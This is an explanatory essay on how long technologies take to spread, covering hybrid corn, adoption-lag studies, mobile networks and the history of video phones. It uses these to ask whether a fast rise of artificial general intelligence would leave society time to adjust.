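# How long technologies take to spread, and whether fast AI progress would leave time to adjust

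## From a working invention to general use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, firms and countries that could use it. It usually begins some time after inventors have a working version, and it can go on for decades. That is still quick compared with the distant past, when the main tools people grew up with remained the main ones in their old age. According to Our World in Data, a publication on long-run global trends, recent generations have commonly seen technologies that were unimaginable in their youth become ordinary later in life.

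Some people treat the delay as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reason that if past inventions took years or decades to reach general use, AGI might too, which would give everyone time to prepare. Whether they are right depends on which delay they mean, because several things happen between an invention and its consequences.

The first handheld mobile phone dates from 1973 and weighed a kilogram, according to *Some examples of technology timelines*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. The DynaTAC 8000X reached the market only in 1983, on the first American "1G" network, after $100 million of development. It needed ten hours of charging for half an hour of talk, but thousands of people joined waiting lists to get one. The Nokia 1011 followed in 1992, and over the next years manufacturers made phones lighter and added browsers, cameras and music.

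The invention here is the 1973 handset, which worked, and the product is the 1983 version, which customers could buy. Adoption is people taking up the phone, which they did mostly from the 1990s on. The effects of adoption include the disappearance of phone boxes and friends no longer fixing a meeting place in advance. Reluctance doesn't explain all of the delay, because there was nothing to adopt for the first ten years, and demand exceeded supply in 1983.

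Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, applies much the same sequence to AI. The slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology* go from methods to products, then to early adoption, then to what he calls adaptation. In his example, the method is large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the product is a code editor built on them. The early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and the adaptation is extremely personalised software. In an interview with O'Reilly, the technology publisher, Narayanan said the stages don't advance together because adoption, unlike capabilities, depends on how fast people change their behaviour and how fast organisations work out new business models.

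### AGI and takeoff

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people at essentially all cognitive work. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, lists eight other definitions. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it. The definitions include OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", a stricter standard of matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and the automation of nearly all AI research.

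The question of delay makes sense only under some definitions. One term on the list, "transformative AI", means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI does not count as transformative until those effects have arrived, so it makes no sense to ask how long they would take to follow. The question remains open if the definition is based on what AI can do.

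Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and a fast takeoff takes months or less. Takeoff too is defined by capability, so it could in principle happen entirely on one company's computers while the public kept using older models.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Their first stage begins when a system with the capability exists, "likely within the company that developed it". They do not separately mark when anyone outside the company first learns of it.

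### Three intervals

Adding that event gives three intervals.

- The disclosure lag runs from the time a capability first exists until people outside its developer learn of it.
- The adoption lag runs from a technology's invention until a given country, firm or population takes it up.
- The adjustment period runs from the time outsiders learn of a capability until its effects have become too large to reverse.

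Any of these lags can be long while another is short. Optical character recognition, which converts printed text into text a computer can process, had almost no disclosure lag. Ray Kurzweil founded a company in 1974 that developed the first software able to read virtually any font, and he demonstrated it on American television. Yet Adobe Acrobat, the standard program for PDF documents, gained the feature only in 2008, according to *Some examples of technology timelines*. The adoption lag also varied between users. Blind readers had a pressing use for the machines and adopted them a generation before most office workers.

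The iPhone reversed the pattern. Apple developed it in secret, so rival manufacturers learned of it late, and customers were buying it within months of its announcement in 2007. Nokia, then the dominant phone maker, had a few years to respond but failed.

The best example of a short adjustment period after a long disclosure lag comes from a reader's comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a survey of 50 technologies by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the point of view of the Aztecs. European shipwrights had improved their vessels gradually over centuries, but this gave the Aztecs no time to prepare, because they didn't encounter the resulting ships until 1519. Their capital fell in 1521, though the ships were only part of the cause, since smallpox and Spain's local allies did much of the damage.

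### The reassuring argument

With the intervals apart, the case for expecting time to adjust can be set out in three lines:

1. Technologies spread slowly after they become feasible.
2. AGI would be a technology.
3. So society will have years in which to notice AGI and respond to it.

The first premise has good support. The usual example is electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after firms began to electrify. They add that the comparison has limits, because software reaches its users almost instantly and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

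*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest recent defence of this outlook. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that a long series of steps separates a gain in capability from an effect on society, with a chance for people to intervene at each one. They also write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

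Their position is more careful than the three lines above suggest. They do not expect the effects of AI to be mild or easy to foresee. Their economic case rests on slow diffusion, while their safety case rests mainly on the claim that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. So a reader could accept everything they write about slow adoption and still think AGI is dangerous.

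Suppose a capability first exists at time 0, outsiders learn of it at time *D*, the general population adopts it at time *L*, and its effects become irreversible at time *E*. The disclosure lag is then *D*, the adoption lag is *L*, and the adjustment period is *E − D*. Studies of past technologies mostly measure *L*. To infer a long adjustment period from a long adoption lag, one has to assume that *D* is small and that *E* does not come long before *L*.

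Suppose the adoption lag is 20 years and outsiders learn of the capability after one year. If nothing irreversible happens before general use, they have 19 years to adjust. If irreversible effects come after 18 months, they have only six months, even though the adoption lag is still 20 years. If those effects (*E*) come before outsiders learn of the capability (*D*), they have no time to adjust.

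One objection to the argument concerns *D*. Slow adoption doesn't show how soon outsiders learned that a technology existed. Video phones and Bitcoin were public for years while most people did without them, so outsiders had plenty of warning. But they had it because the inventors chose to show their work, and a long adoption lag doesn't guarantee that inventors will do so. Part of the 20 years can pass before anyone outside knows about the invention. This objection needs no special theory of AI, and it holds even if AGI would spread as slowly as electricity did.

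The other objection concerns *E*, and it depends on what AGI could do before the public had it. Developers can use a model inside their own organisation before they release it, or without ever releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. In the terms above, the developer's own adoption lag may be close to zero. If the most consequential use of AGI is further AI research, a fast takeoff might need only the developer to adopt it, and the takeoff's speed would not depend on how quickly hospitals, schools and factories did. Sarma and colleagues argue, more mildly, that dangerous capabilities can matter before they are widespread, so safety and security measures should respond to what systems can do, while policy on jobs and education can wait for economic evidence.

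Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They do not think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are largely outside the systems, where better design would not remove them. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer's internal use of AGI would run into those obstacles soon enough to matter. In a footnote, they grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improving AI arrives. That is a large concession here, because people would most need time to adjust if AI were improving itself.

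### How technologies have arrived

Past technologies have also differed in how visible their progress was. *Some examples of technology timelines* describes several patterns in the histories of about a dozen technologies. The aim was to become "marginally less confused" about how AGI might arrive.

Contact lenses improved in public over a century. A German ophthalmologist, Fick, published a description of his glass lenses in 1888, after trying them on rabbits, himself and a few volunteers. People could bear them for a couple of hours. Plastic lenses came in 1939, and by 1949 there were smaller ones that covered only the cornea and could be worn for up to 16 hours. Softer and more breathable materials followed in the 1970s and 1980s. The writer found no point at which contact lenses had "become good". Weather forecasting also improved gradually, from a standing joke in the 1860s to something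 people plan their week around. Both technologies developed openly, yet there was no moment when an observer would have known to react.

Speech recognition took just as long to develop but became useful much more abruptly. Bell Labs built a machine that recognized spoken digits in 1952. IBM's Shoebox recognized 16 words in 1962, and a system from Carnegie Mellon University recognized 1,011 in 1976. Commercial products of the 1990s worked, but not well, and one required the speaker to pause between words. Then, around the time of Apple's Siri in 2011, voice recognition became good enough for ordinary use. The writer argues that usefulness has a threshold. A system that improves from 55% to 75% accuracy is still unusable, but one that improves from 75% to 95% comes to be used everywhere. The percentages are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it complicates the idea of outsiders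 "knowing" about a technology. Everyone knew for decades that speech recognition existed, but there was no version worth using until late, and experience with the bad versions was a poor guide to when a good one would come.

The iPhone and the atomic bomb are examples of a third pattern, in which developers work in secret and then reveal something far better than what came before. Flying cars are an example of a fourth. Prototypes have existed since at least 1926, but fuel costs, noise and regulation have kept flying cars out of general use.

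The post offers these as scenarios for AGI but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It covers technologies chosen by no particular method, and it concludes that there were "no sweeping conclusions to be had". That seems right, since a few hand-picked histories can show that a pattern is possible but not how often it occurs.

Sempere estimated how often technologies progress in sudden jumps by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with this question in mind. He read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. Nineteen had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps (24% of the sample) big, including those in nuclear weapons, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. These are one person's quick judgements, and he warned that his interest in sudden jumps might have led him to see too many.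 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a stricter standard and thinks the chance of a large jump in any given technology is quite low. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* still reports ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century's worth of earlier progress.

Both counts concern the pace of capability, so they don't give the time from invention to use, but they do bear on how much warning people get. When progress is smooth, an outsider can see roughly what is coming if the trend is public and they follow it. The commenter who brought up the Aztecs doubted that this happens often enough for smooth progress to be much comfort, because the people watching are usually a few specialists who may not know what the numbers will lead to. Sempere answered with the example of wartime radar. Its developers went through several versions,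 each somewhat better than the last, but he still counted it as a jump because the work moved so fast. German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had deployed it.

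## Measuring how long technologies have taken to spread

Since the 1950s, economists have measured how long inventions take to spread, and their figures are the main support for the claim that technologies spread slowly. The best-known averages are four to five decades, but they measure something narrower than general use.

### Hybrid corn

Studies of how technologies spread usually start with hybrid corn. American farmers once grew open-pollinated corn, which the wind fertilises more or less at random. Hybrid corn comes from a controlled crossing of inbred strains and yields more. In 1918 Donald Jones, a plant breeder in Connecticut, suggested a type of cross that made the seed practical to produce. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and on 90% in 1940.

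The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took these shares for 31 states and fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each:

*P* = *K* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *P* is the share of corn land under hybrids at time *t*, and exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. *b* determines how fast hybrids spread, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. *P* grows at the rate *bP*(1 − *P*/*K*), so growth is slow at first, when *P* is small, fastest when *P* reaches half the ceiling, and slow again as *P* nears *K*.

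Griliches estimated *K* = 1 and *b* = 1.02 for Iowa. With *t* in years from 1940, *a* works out to 2.23. In 1935, *t* is −5, so *a* + *bt* is 2.23 − 5.10 = −2.87. Since exp(2.87) is about 17.6, *P* is 1/18.6, or 5.4%. In 1940, *t* is 0 and exp(−2.23) is about 0.11, so *P* is 1/1.11, or 90%. Both are close to the recorded shares.

Alabama's curve has a ceiling of 80% and rises at half the speed of Iowa's (*b* = 0.51). It took 8.6 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, against 4.3 years in Iowa. But it also started 12 years later, which accounts for most of the gap between the two states. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) warned against blaming southern farmers for this gap. A hybrid bred for Iowa doesn't suit Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s. Until then, Alabama's farmers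 had no suitable hybrid to adopt, just as customers had no mobile phones to buy before 1983.

Griliches explained the differences between areas mostly by profit. Seed companies first entered the areas with the most corn, where they expected to sell most. Farmers then switched faster where yields were already high, because a gain of 15 to 20% adds more bushels on good land. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes this for the early years. Hybrids outyielded the old varieties in nearly all of Iowa's field trials, but he argues that they had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He credits a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then persuaded more farmers, because one of the hybrids withstood them well. The logistic curve fits the acreage whoever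 is right, so a good fit is little evidence of the cause.

The curve is also poor at forecasting early on, because the first few years of data reveal little about the ceiling. Take two curves with *b* = 1, one with *K* = 1 and *a* = −5, the other with *K* = 0.5 and *a* = −4.3. Both start at 0.7%. Two years later they stand at 4.7% and 4.6%, too close to tell apart with ordinary survey data, though the first will level off at 100% and the second at 50%. Griliches could estimate his ceilings because the spread was well advanced by the time he wrote. He called the curve a "summary device" and later remarked that time in it was "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the formula rises with the passage of time and nothing in the formula explains why.

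### Why the curve fails for intensity of use

The logistic curve levels off at a fixed ceiling. This works for the extensive margin, meaning the share of possible users who have adopted a technology at all, because that share cannot pass 100%. The intensive margin, meaning how much adopters use the technology, has no such limit. A household that got electricity for its lamps could later add a refrigerator and then air conditioning.

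*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) illustrates the difference with bank cards. The number of card payments per person is the share of people who have a card multiplied by the number of payments per cardholder. The share levels off when everyone has a card, but payments per cardholder can keep rising. Similarly, a survey of the extensive margin counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do.

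Even the corn figures slightly mix how many farmers used hybrids with how much each farmer planted. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers who had tried them ran ahead of the share of land planted with them. This matters less than it would for electricity, because a farmer's use of hybrids is limited by the amount of land he has, while a customer's use of electricity can keep growing.

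*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) assembled figures for about 115 technologies in over 150 countries. It found that use did not follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve once it took into account how intensively each technology was used. Comin and Mestieri report a fuller test, which fitted a separate curve to each technology in each country. The logistic fitted badly in 2,084 (53%) of the 3,921 cases that allowed a fair test. In just over half of these, the ceiling kept rising. In others the curve sloped downward, as with cars per person in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars.

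The curves still have a similar shape. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, use rises steeply at first and then bends towards a steady trend. The curves for different countries look like a single curve shifted sideways, depending on when the technology arrived, and up or down, depending on how heavily the country uses it.

### Inferring an adoption lag

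Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, turned the sideways shift into an estimate of each country's adoption lag. Leaving out an adjustment for national income, their equation amounts to this:

log of use = country's level + common trend + *c* × ln(*t* − *T*)

*T* is the year the technology arrived in the country, and the lag is *T* minus the year of invention. Only the last term of the equation curves over time, and it curves most just after *T*. If *c* is 1 and the other terms are ignored, use is proportional to the years since arrival, so it grows by 20% between the fifth year and the sixth but by 2% between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. If two countries have the same technology in the same year, and use in one is growing much faster but its growth is slowing sharply, the equation implies that the technology arrived there later.

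In Comin and Hobijn's model, the bend comes from an assumption about how technologies improve. They treat a technology as a series of versions, each somewhat more productive than the last. Producers gain from having more versions to choose from, but the first few add most to their choice. Growth is therefore fast soon after the technology arrives and slows as versions accumulate.

Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to American data, which they thought the most reliable. They then kept the American values for the trend and for *c*, and estimated the level and arrival year that best fitted the data for every other country. For steam and motor ships, which they dated from an American steamboat patent of 1788, they estimated arrival years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan's date is later than Argentina's because its growth path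 was steeper. Japan's merchant fleet was also larger, but that raises only its level.

These dates are inferences, so they don't depend on anyone having observed a first ship, or on anything in particular having happened in Nigeria in 1959. The method also assumes that each country stays a constant number of years behind the newest version, which is almost certainly not exactly true over two centuries. But it can be applied widely, because figures for total tonnage or total electricity exist for many countries, whereas surveys of who has adopted what are rare.

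Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The mean lag was 47 years in their 2008 draft and 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). The draft's median was lower, at 35 years, because some very long lags pull up the mean. Its estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. The average lag was 118 years for steam and motor ships, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet. Differences between technologies accounted for about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

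Newer technologies arrived faster. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter, and this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn concluded that the acceleration began long before digital technology. They added that "this trend cannot go on forever". The internet, dated to 1983 in their data, had a lag of 8 years. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years a decade from there, they would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002 and then turn negative, which is impossible.

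The averages cover many poor countries, and the lags for the United States are far shorter. Calculated from the draft's figures, they are about 2 years for the telephone, 15 for cars, 20 for electricity, 8 for personal computers and 5 for the internet. Lags like these are a better starting point than the 45-year average for estimating how soon a new technology will affect the country that developed it.

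### The 2026 update

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, have brought the series closer to the present by adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied a later version of the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The mean lag was 41 years, but lags again varied widely. The table dates the older technologies from the events Comin and Hobijn chose.

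| Technology | Event that dates the invention | Mean lag (years) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788, American steamboat patent | 119 | 38 |
| Electricity | 1882, commercial power station in New York | 49 | 73 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | 56 | 35 |
| Cellphones | 1973, first call from a portable phone | 14 | 71 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 | 21 |
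| Internet | 1983, its common protocol, TCP/IP | 6 | 43 |
| 3G networks | 2001, public launch in Japan | 7 | 43 |
| 4G networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 | 32 |

A lag of six years puts the internet's arrival in the average country in 1989, when hardly anyone outside universities and laboratories was using it. These lags therefore end near the bottom of the S-curve, when a country begins to use a technology. General use can come many years later, so a short lag in the table doesn't mean that a society absorbed the technology quickly.

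The table also shows that later inventions don't always spread faster. Solar power took longer to spread than electricity, and electric cars took more than twice as long as cellphones, which were invented in the same year. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, the difficulty of scaling up and government support may explain why the green technologies differ so much from the digital ones.

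The paper's abstract summarizes the trend more simply, with lags falling from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second figure does not match the paper's results. Only two of the 31 technologies, 3G and 4G, date from after 2000, and their lags of 7 and 2 years average about 5. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 16.5 years, so "post-2000" may be a mistake for "post-1950". Lags fall on either reading, but quoting the abstract would overstate the lag for the newest technologies about threefold.

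Technologies that reach poor countries sooner are not always used more there. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, compared steam and motor ships in Britain and Indonesia with personal computers in the United States and Vietnam. Indonesia trailed Britain by 131 years in adopting ships, while Vietnam trailed the United States by only 11 in adopting computers, but the gap in how much the countries used the technology was larger for computers. Across the 25 technologies they studied, the delay between adoption in rich and poor countries shrank over time, but the gap in use widened. Fink and colleagues find the same for technologies invented before 1990. On average, developing countries use a technology about half as intensively as advanced countries do.

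### Extending the trend to 2022

One could try to use the trend to predict the lag for generative AI, with 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, as its date of invention. Fink and colleagues don't make this forecast, but their regressions, which fit a line to the logarithm of the lag, contain everything it needs. For all countries the line is:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

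For a technology invented in 2022, the term in brackets is 202, so the logarithm of the lag is 4.350 − 2.242 = 2.108, and the lag is exp(2.108), or about 8 years. Because the line is drawn in logarithms, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention and never goes below zero. This is an advantage over Comin and Hobijn's constant reduction of 4.3 years a decade, which would eventually make the lag negative.

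The result depends heavily on which estimates go into the regression. The fitted line gives 10 years for advanced economies alone and 1.6 years for technologies invented after 1990.

Neither alternative is convincing. The separate lines for the two groups imply that developing countries would adopt an invention of 2022 after 8 years and advanced economies after 10. The lines cross around 1980 and put advanced economies behind for anything invented later, but in the data those economies have consistently adopted early. The lines fit two centuries tolerably well but give implausible results for recent inventions, which matter most here. A ten-year lag would also mean that generative AI arrives in advanced economies in 2032, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 500 million monthly users that Fink and colleagues report for ChatGPT by mid-2023.

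The figure of 1.6 years comes from three successive generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G, each of which could build on the masts, companies and customers of the one before. Their lags were 8, 7 and 2 years, and the steep downward line depends largely on the drop from 7 to 2. The trend may be a good guide to 5G, but it is not much evidence about other kinds of technology.

Even the 8-year figure has a wide margin of error. For solar power the same equation gives 17 or 18 years, but the estimate from the data was 56. For 4G it gives 9 or 10, but the estimate was 2. Errors in those proportions would put the lag for an invention of 2022 anywhere from under 2 years to about 26. The equation's only input is the year of invention, so it gives the same lag for a technology that needs new power lines as for one invented in the same year that people can open in a browser. The trend makes a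 lag of 40 or 50 years look unlikely for AI, but it is too imprecise to show whether the lag will be closer to 2 years or 20.

### How good are the data?

The length of a lag depends on which starting date researchers choose. For hybrid corn, they could choose Jones's cross in 1918, the first commercial sale in 1925 or the start of widespread adoption in 1932, all of which appear in Sutch's account. Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, so its lag was 18, 11 or 4 years. Electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would give a lag of over a century.

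The choice of invention date affects the trend as well as single cases. The arrival year comes from the data on use, so moving the invention date by ten years changes the lag by ten years. Cellphones have a lag of 14 years counted from the 1973 prototype, but only 4 counted from the first sale in 1983. The lags for the three mobile networks are all counted from commercial launch. Counting the cellphone lag the same way would bring it much closer to 4G's. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore come from counting newer technologies from a later stage of development.

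Nearly all of these starting dates also mark public events, such as a patent, a demonstration or a launch. The measured lag excludes any time before then when an inventor had a working version in private, so the studies don't estimate the disclosure lag.

Another weakness of the figures for 2G, 3G and 4G is that they count everyone a network covers, including people without a phone, whereas the data on cellphones count users and those on electric cars count vehicles. Coverage can spread to most of a country as soon as operators put up the masts. Counting coverage also weakens the finding that developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones, since the researchers measured how far the signal reaches.

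The averages leave out many estimates. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278, discarding those that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Fink and colleagues kept 1,275 of 2,233, excluding 43%. They excluded 61% of the estimates for the three mobile networks, including 87 of the 110 for 2G. The regressions then drop another 38 lags, the fastest cases of all, because they are zero or less and so have no logarithm.

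Comin and Hobijn give three reasons for the impossible dates. Some countries' data are too noisy to show a bend in the curve. In others, including some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war, use accelerated when the model predicted it would slow. And some records begin so long after adoption that they show only the flat part of the curve. It is hard to say whether discarding these cases raises or lowers the average lag. Removing impossibly early arrivals raises it, and the discarded cases may include countries that adopted early but started keeping records late. But Comin and Hobijn warn that they often lack usable estimates for old technologies in poor countries, where lags were long, and those gaps would lower the average.

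Some of the surviving estimates also vary between papers. Passenger railways have a mean lag of 101 years in Comin and Hobijn's draft, 72 in Comin and Mestieri's chapter and 78 in the WIPO paper, though all three use 1825 as the invention date. For the internet, the figures are 8, 7 and 6 years. The sample of countries changed, and Comin and Mestieri took their common curve from Britain and France as well as the United States. Differences of a few years between old technologies therefore mean very little, but the gap between railways and the internet is far too large to come from such changes.

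Recent technologies also look fast because their slowest adopters are not yet in the data. The 4G data run from 2012 to 2023, so they could not yet show a 50-year lag in any country. The WIPO paper has usable estimates for 4G in 32 countries and for electricity in 73. The average 4G lag can rise as more countries build networks, though probably not by decades.

The selection of technologies has the opposite effect. Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had both adopted widely. An invention that worked but never caught on has no arrival date, so it cannot lengthen the average. Flying cars, for example, are still missing from the list a century after the first prototypes. Electric cars are included, with a lag of 37 years, because people eventually bought them, but someone drawing up the list in 1990 would have had no reason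 to include them.

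## Video phones: from the 1927 demonstration to everyday use

A list of widely adopted technologies made in 1990 would also have left out video phones. AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone network, had demonstrated an early version in 1927, but video calls became routine for much of the public only in 2020. That 93-year lag is about twice the average in the adoption studies, and the public could have known about video phones throughout.

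### Demonstrations and booths

The idea of the video phone is almost as old as the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and a French scientific publication described a "telectroscope" a year later (Spaulding 2018, *Reinventing Television and Family Life, 1960-1990*).

On 7 April 1927 AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, watched from New York as Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, spoke from Washington. The video went only one way. A spinning disk scanned the image, and its motor had to stay synchronized with one at the receiving end. The signal needed several phone lines, according to Hackaday's *Where Are Our Video Phones* (2022). The *Boston Globe* thought the feat had "no definite purpose", as Uenuma (2020) reports in *Video Chat Is Helping Us Stay Connected in Lockdown*.

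By 1930 Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had a two-way version, the ikonophone, running between booths in the company's New York offices. More than 17,000 people came to see it, but AT&T never put it on sale. Germany became the first country to offer video calls to the public when its post office opened a service in 1936, with booths in post offices. Spaulding lists Berlin, Hamburg, Leipzig, Cologne and Nuremberg among the cities it linked.

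AT&T tried again with the Picturephone, which visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could use to talk to someone at Disneyland in California. The demonstration was in April, and paid service began in June, according to Engadget's *50 years ago today, the public got its first taste of video* (2014). Callers went to a booth in New York, Chicago or Washington, and the people they called had to go to a booth in one of the other two cities. Three minutes cost $16 to $27, or about $135 to $230 in 2021 money, according to Science News' *Videocalling needed more than a pandemic to finally take off*. Only about 70 people used the booths in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*.

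### The Picturephone at work

AT&T then turned to businesses. In 1969 the manufacturer Westinghouse tested forty sets linking its Pittsburgh and New York offices. Commercial service opened in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970, with a call from the mayor to the chairman of Alcoa, the aluminium company. The usual figure for the rent is $160 a month, but Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* puts it at $169, almost $1,000 in recent money. AT&T also charged for minutes of use.

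AT&T expected to have 100,000 video phones in use by 1975, according to BizTech (2017), and a million by 1980, according to Digital Trends. Pittsburgh had 32 in 1972 and five in July 1974. Chicago, the only other city with the service, peaked at 453 in 1973. These figures fit PhoneArena's estimate of about 500 subscribers at the peak. Gizmodo gives a figure of only 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973, possibly because one subscriber could rent several sets. Even 500 is only 0.5% of the forecast for 1975. AT&T spent $500 million on research and development between 1966 and 1973, or about $1 million for each set in use at the peak. It abandoned the project in 1973 and ended the last of the service later in the decade.

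Britain's Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, had been counting on its own video phone to bring in new traffic. When it saw the American failure, it turned instead to Prestel, which displayed pages of text on a television set, according to Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New*.

In 1992 AT&T released the VideoPhone 2500, which worked over an ordinary phone line. It cost $1,500 at first and later $1,000. The picture was jerky because it showed ten frames a second, a third of the rate of a Zoom call. AT&T sold fewer than 20,000 in the first five months and withdrew it in 1995.

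### Why so few people wanted one

Price and bandwidth explain much of why early video phones failed. A Picturephone needed three pairs of telephone wires, two for the picture and one for sound and signalling, according to the Early Television Museum, so customers paid for extra wiring as well as a screen. The VideoPhone 2500 needed no extra wires and still sold badly, but it is a poor test of whether price was the obstacle, because it cost at least $1,000 and had a worse picture.

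Another explanation is that people don't like being seen on the telephone. AT&T's corporate historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, told Uenuma that this came as a surprise, though a Bell Labs vice president, Julius Molnar, had written in 1969 that users would be "much concerned with how they will appear". The marketing researchers Steven Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs found in an informal survey that some people would pay extra to stay off camera at home, much as people paid to keep their numbers out of the phone book.

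Spaulding studied how AT&T and the press presented the video phone. AT&T's publicity photographs often showed smiling women using it in living rooms. Journalists worried about what the camera would reveal. According to Bunk's *A Prehistory of Zoom*, which summarises Spaulding's argument, one newspaper warned that people would have to be dressed and shaved from 6 a.m. to midnight, and keep their homes tidy, in case somebody rang.

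This is good evidence that people had the worry, but weaker evidence that it lost AT&T many sales. AT&T never offered the Picturephone for home use, so embarrassment about untidy living rooms can't explain why it failed in Pittsburgh's offices. Some fears did apply to offices, such as having to keep a suitable expression through a long call or being watched by the boss. The telecommunications researcher A. Michael Noll gave these fears more weight, arguing in a 1992 newspaper article, "Videophone: A Flop That Won't Die", that callers value being hidden, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500*.

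In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito argues, as Spaulding explains, that AT&T's engineers wanted a single network for voice, data, graphics and video, with the Picturephone as a first step. He says calling it a failed telephone misses that goal. Alcoa did use its sets partly as computer terminals, looking up company information with the telephone's buttons. The engineers' goal makes AT&T's persistence easier to understand. It sheds less light on why customers stayed away, though they were being asked to pay for a network whose other uses hardly existed yet.

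### The critical-mass model

A video phone is also useless if no one else has one. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product's value to each user depends on how many others use it. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, worked out the consequences in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974), with video calling as his example. Schmalensee (2011) restates the model with simpler numbers in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*.

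Suppose each person has a type *x*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which measures how much they would value being able to call everybody. If a share *f* of the population is connected, the service is worth *x* × *f* to them. At a price *p*, they want it if *xf* is at least *p*, or equivalently if *x* is at least *p*/*f*. Because types are evenly spread, the share of people who want the service is 1 − *p*/*f*.

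The network is in equilibrium when the share who want the service equals the share who have it, so that nobody wants to join or leave. Setting *f* = 1 − *p*/*f* and rearranging gives:

*p* = *f*(1 − *f*)

At a price of 0.16, two values of *f* satisfy the equation, 0.2 and 0.8. Zero is also an equilibrium, because nobody wants to be the only subscriber.

If 25% of people are connected, *p*/*f* is 0.64, so 36% want the service. Once 36% have it, 56% want it, then 71%, then 78%, and the network settles at 80%. If only 19% start out connected, 16% want to stay. At that size the service isn't worth the price even to the keenest user, and the network collapses. The critical mass is 20%, the share a network must exceed to grow to 80% without further help rather than shrink to nothing.

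No network can last at a price above 0.25, even if everyone is connected at the start, because *f*(1 − *f*) is never larger than 0.25. At a price of 0.3, for example, 70% of people would pay if everyone else stayed. The other 30% leave, which makes the service less useful, so the share who want it falls to 57%, then 48%, 37%, 19% and zero.

Lower prices make a network much easier to start:

| Price | Critical mass | Share connected after growth |
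|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

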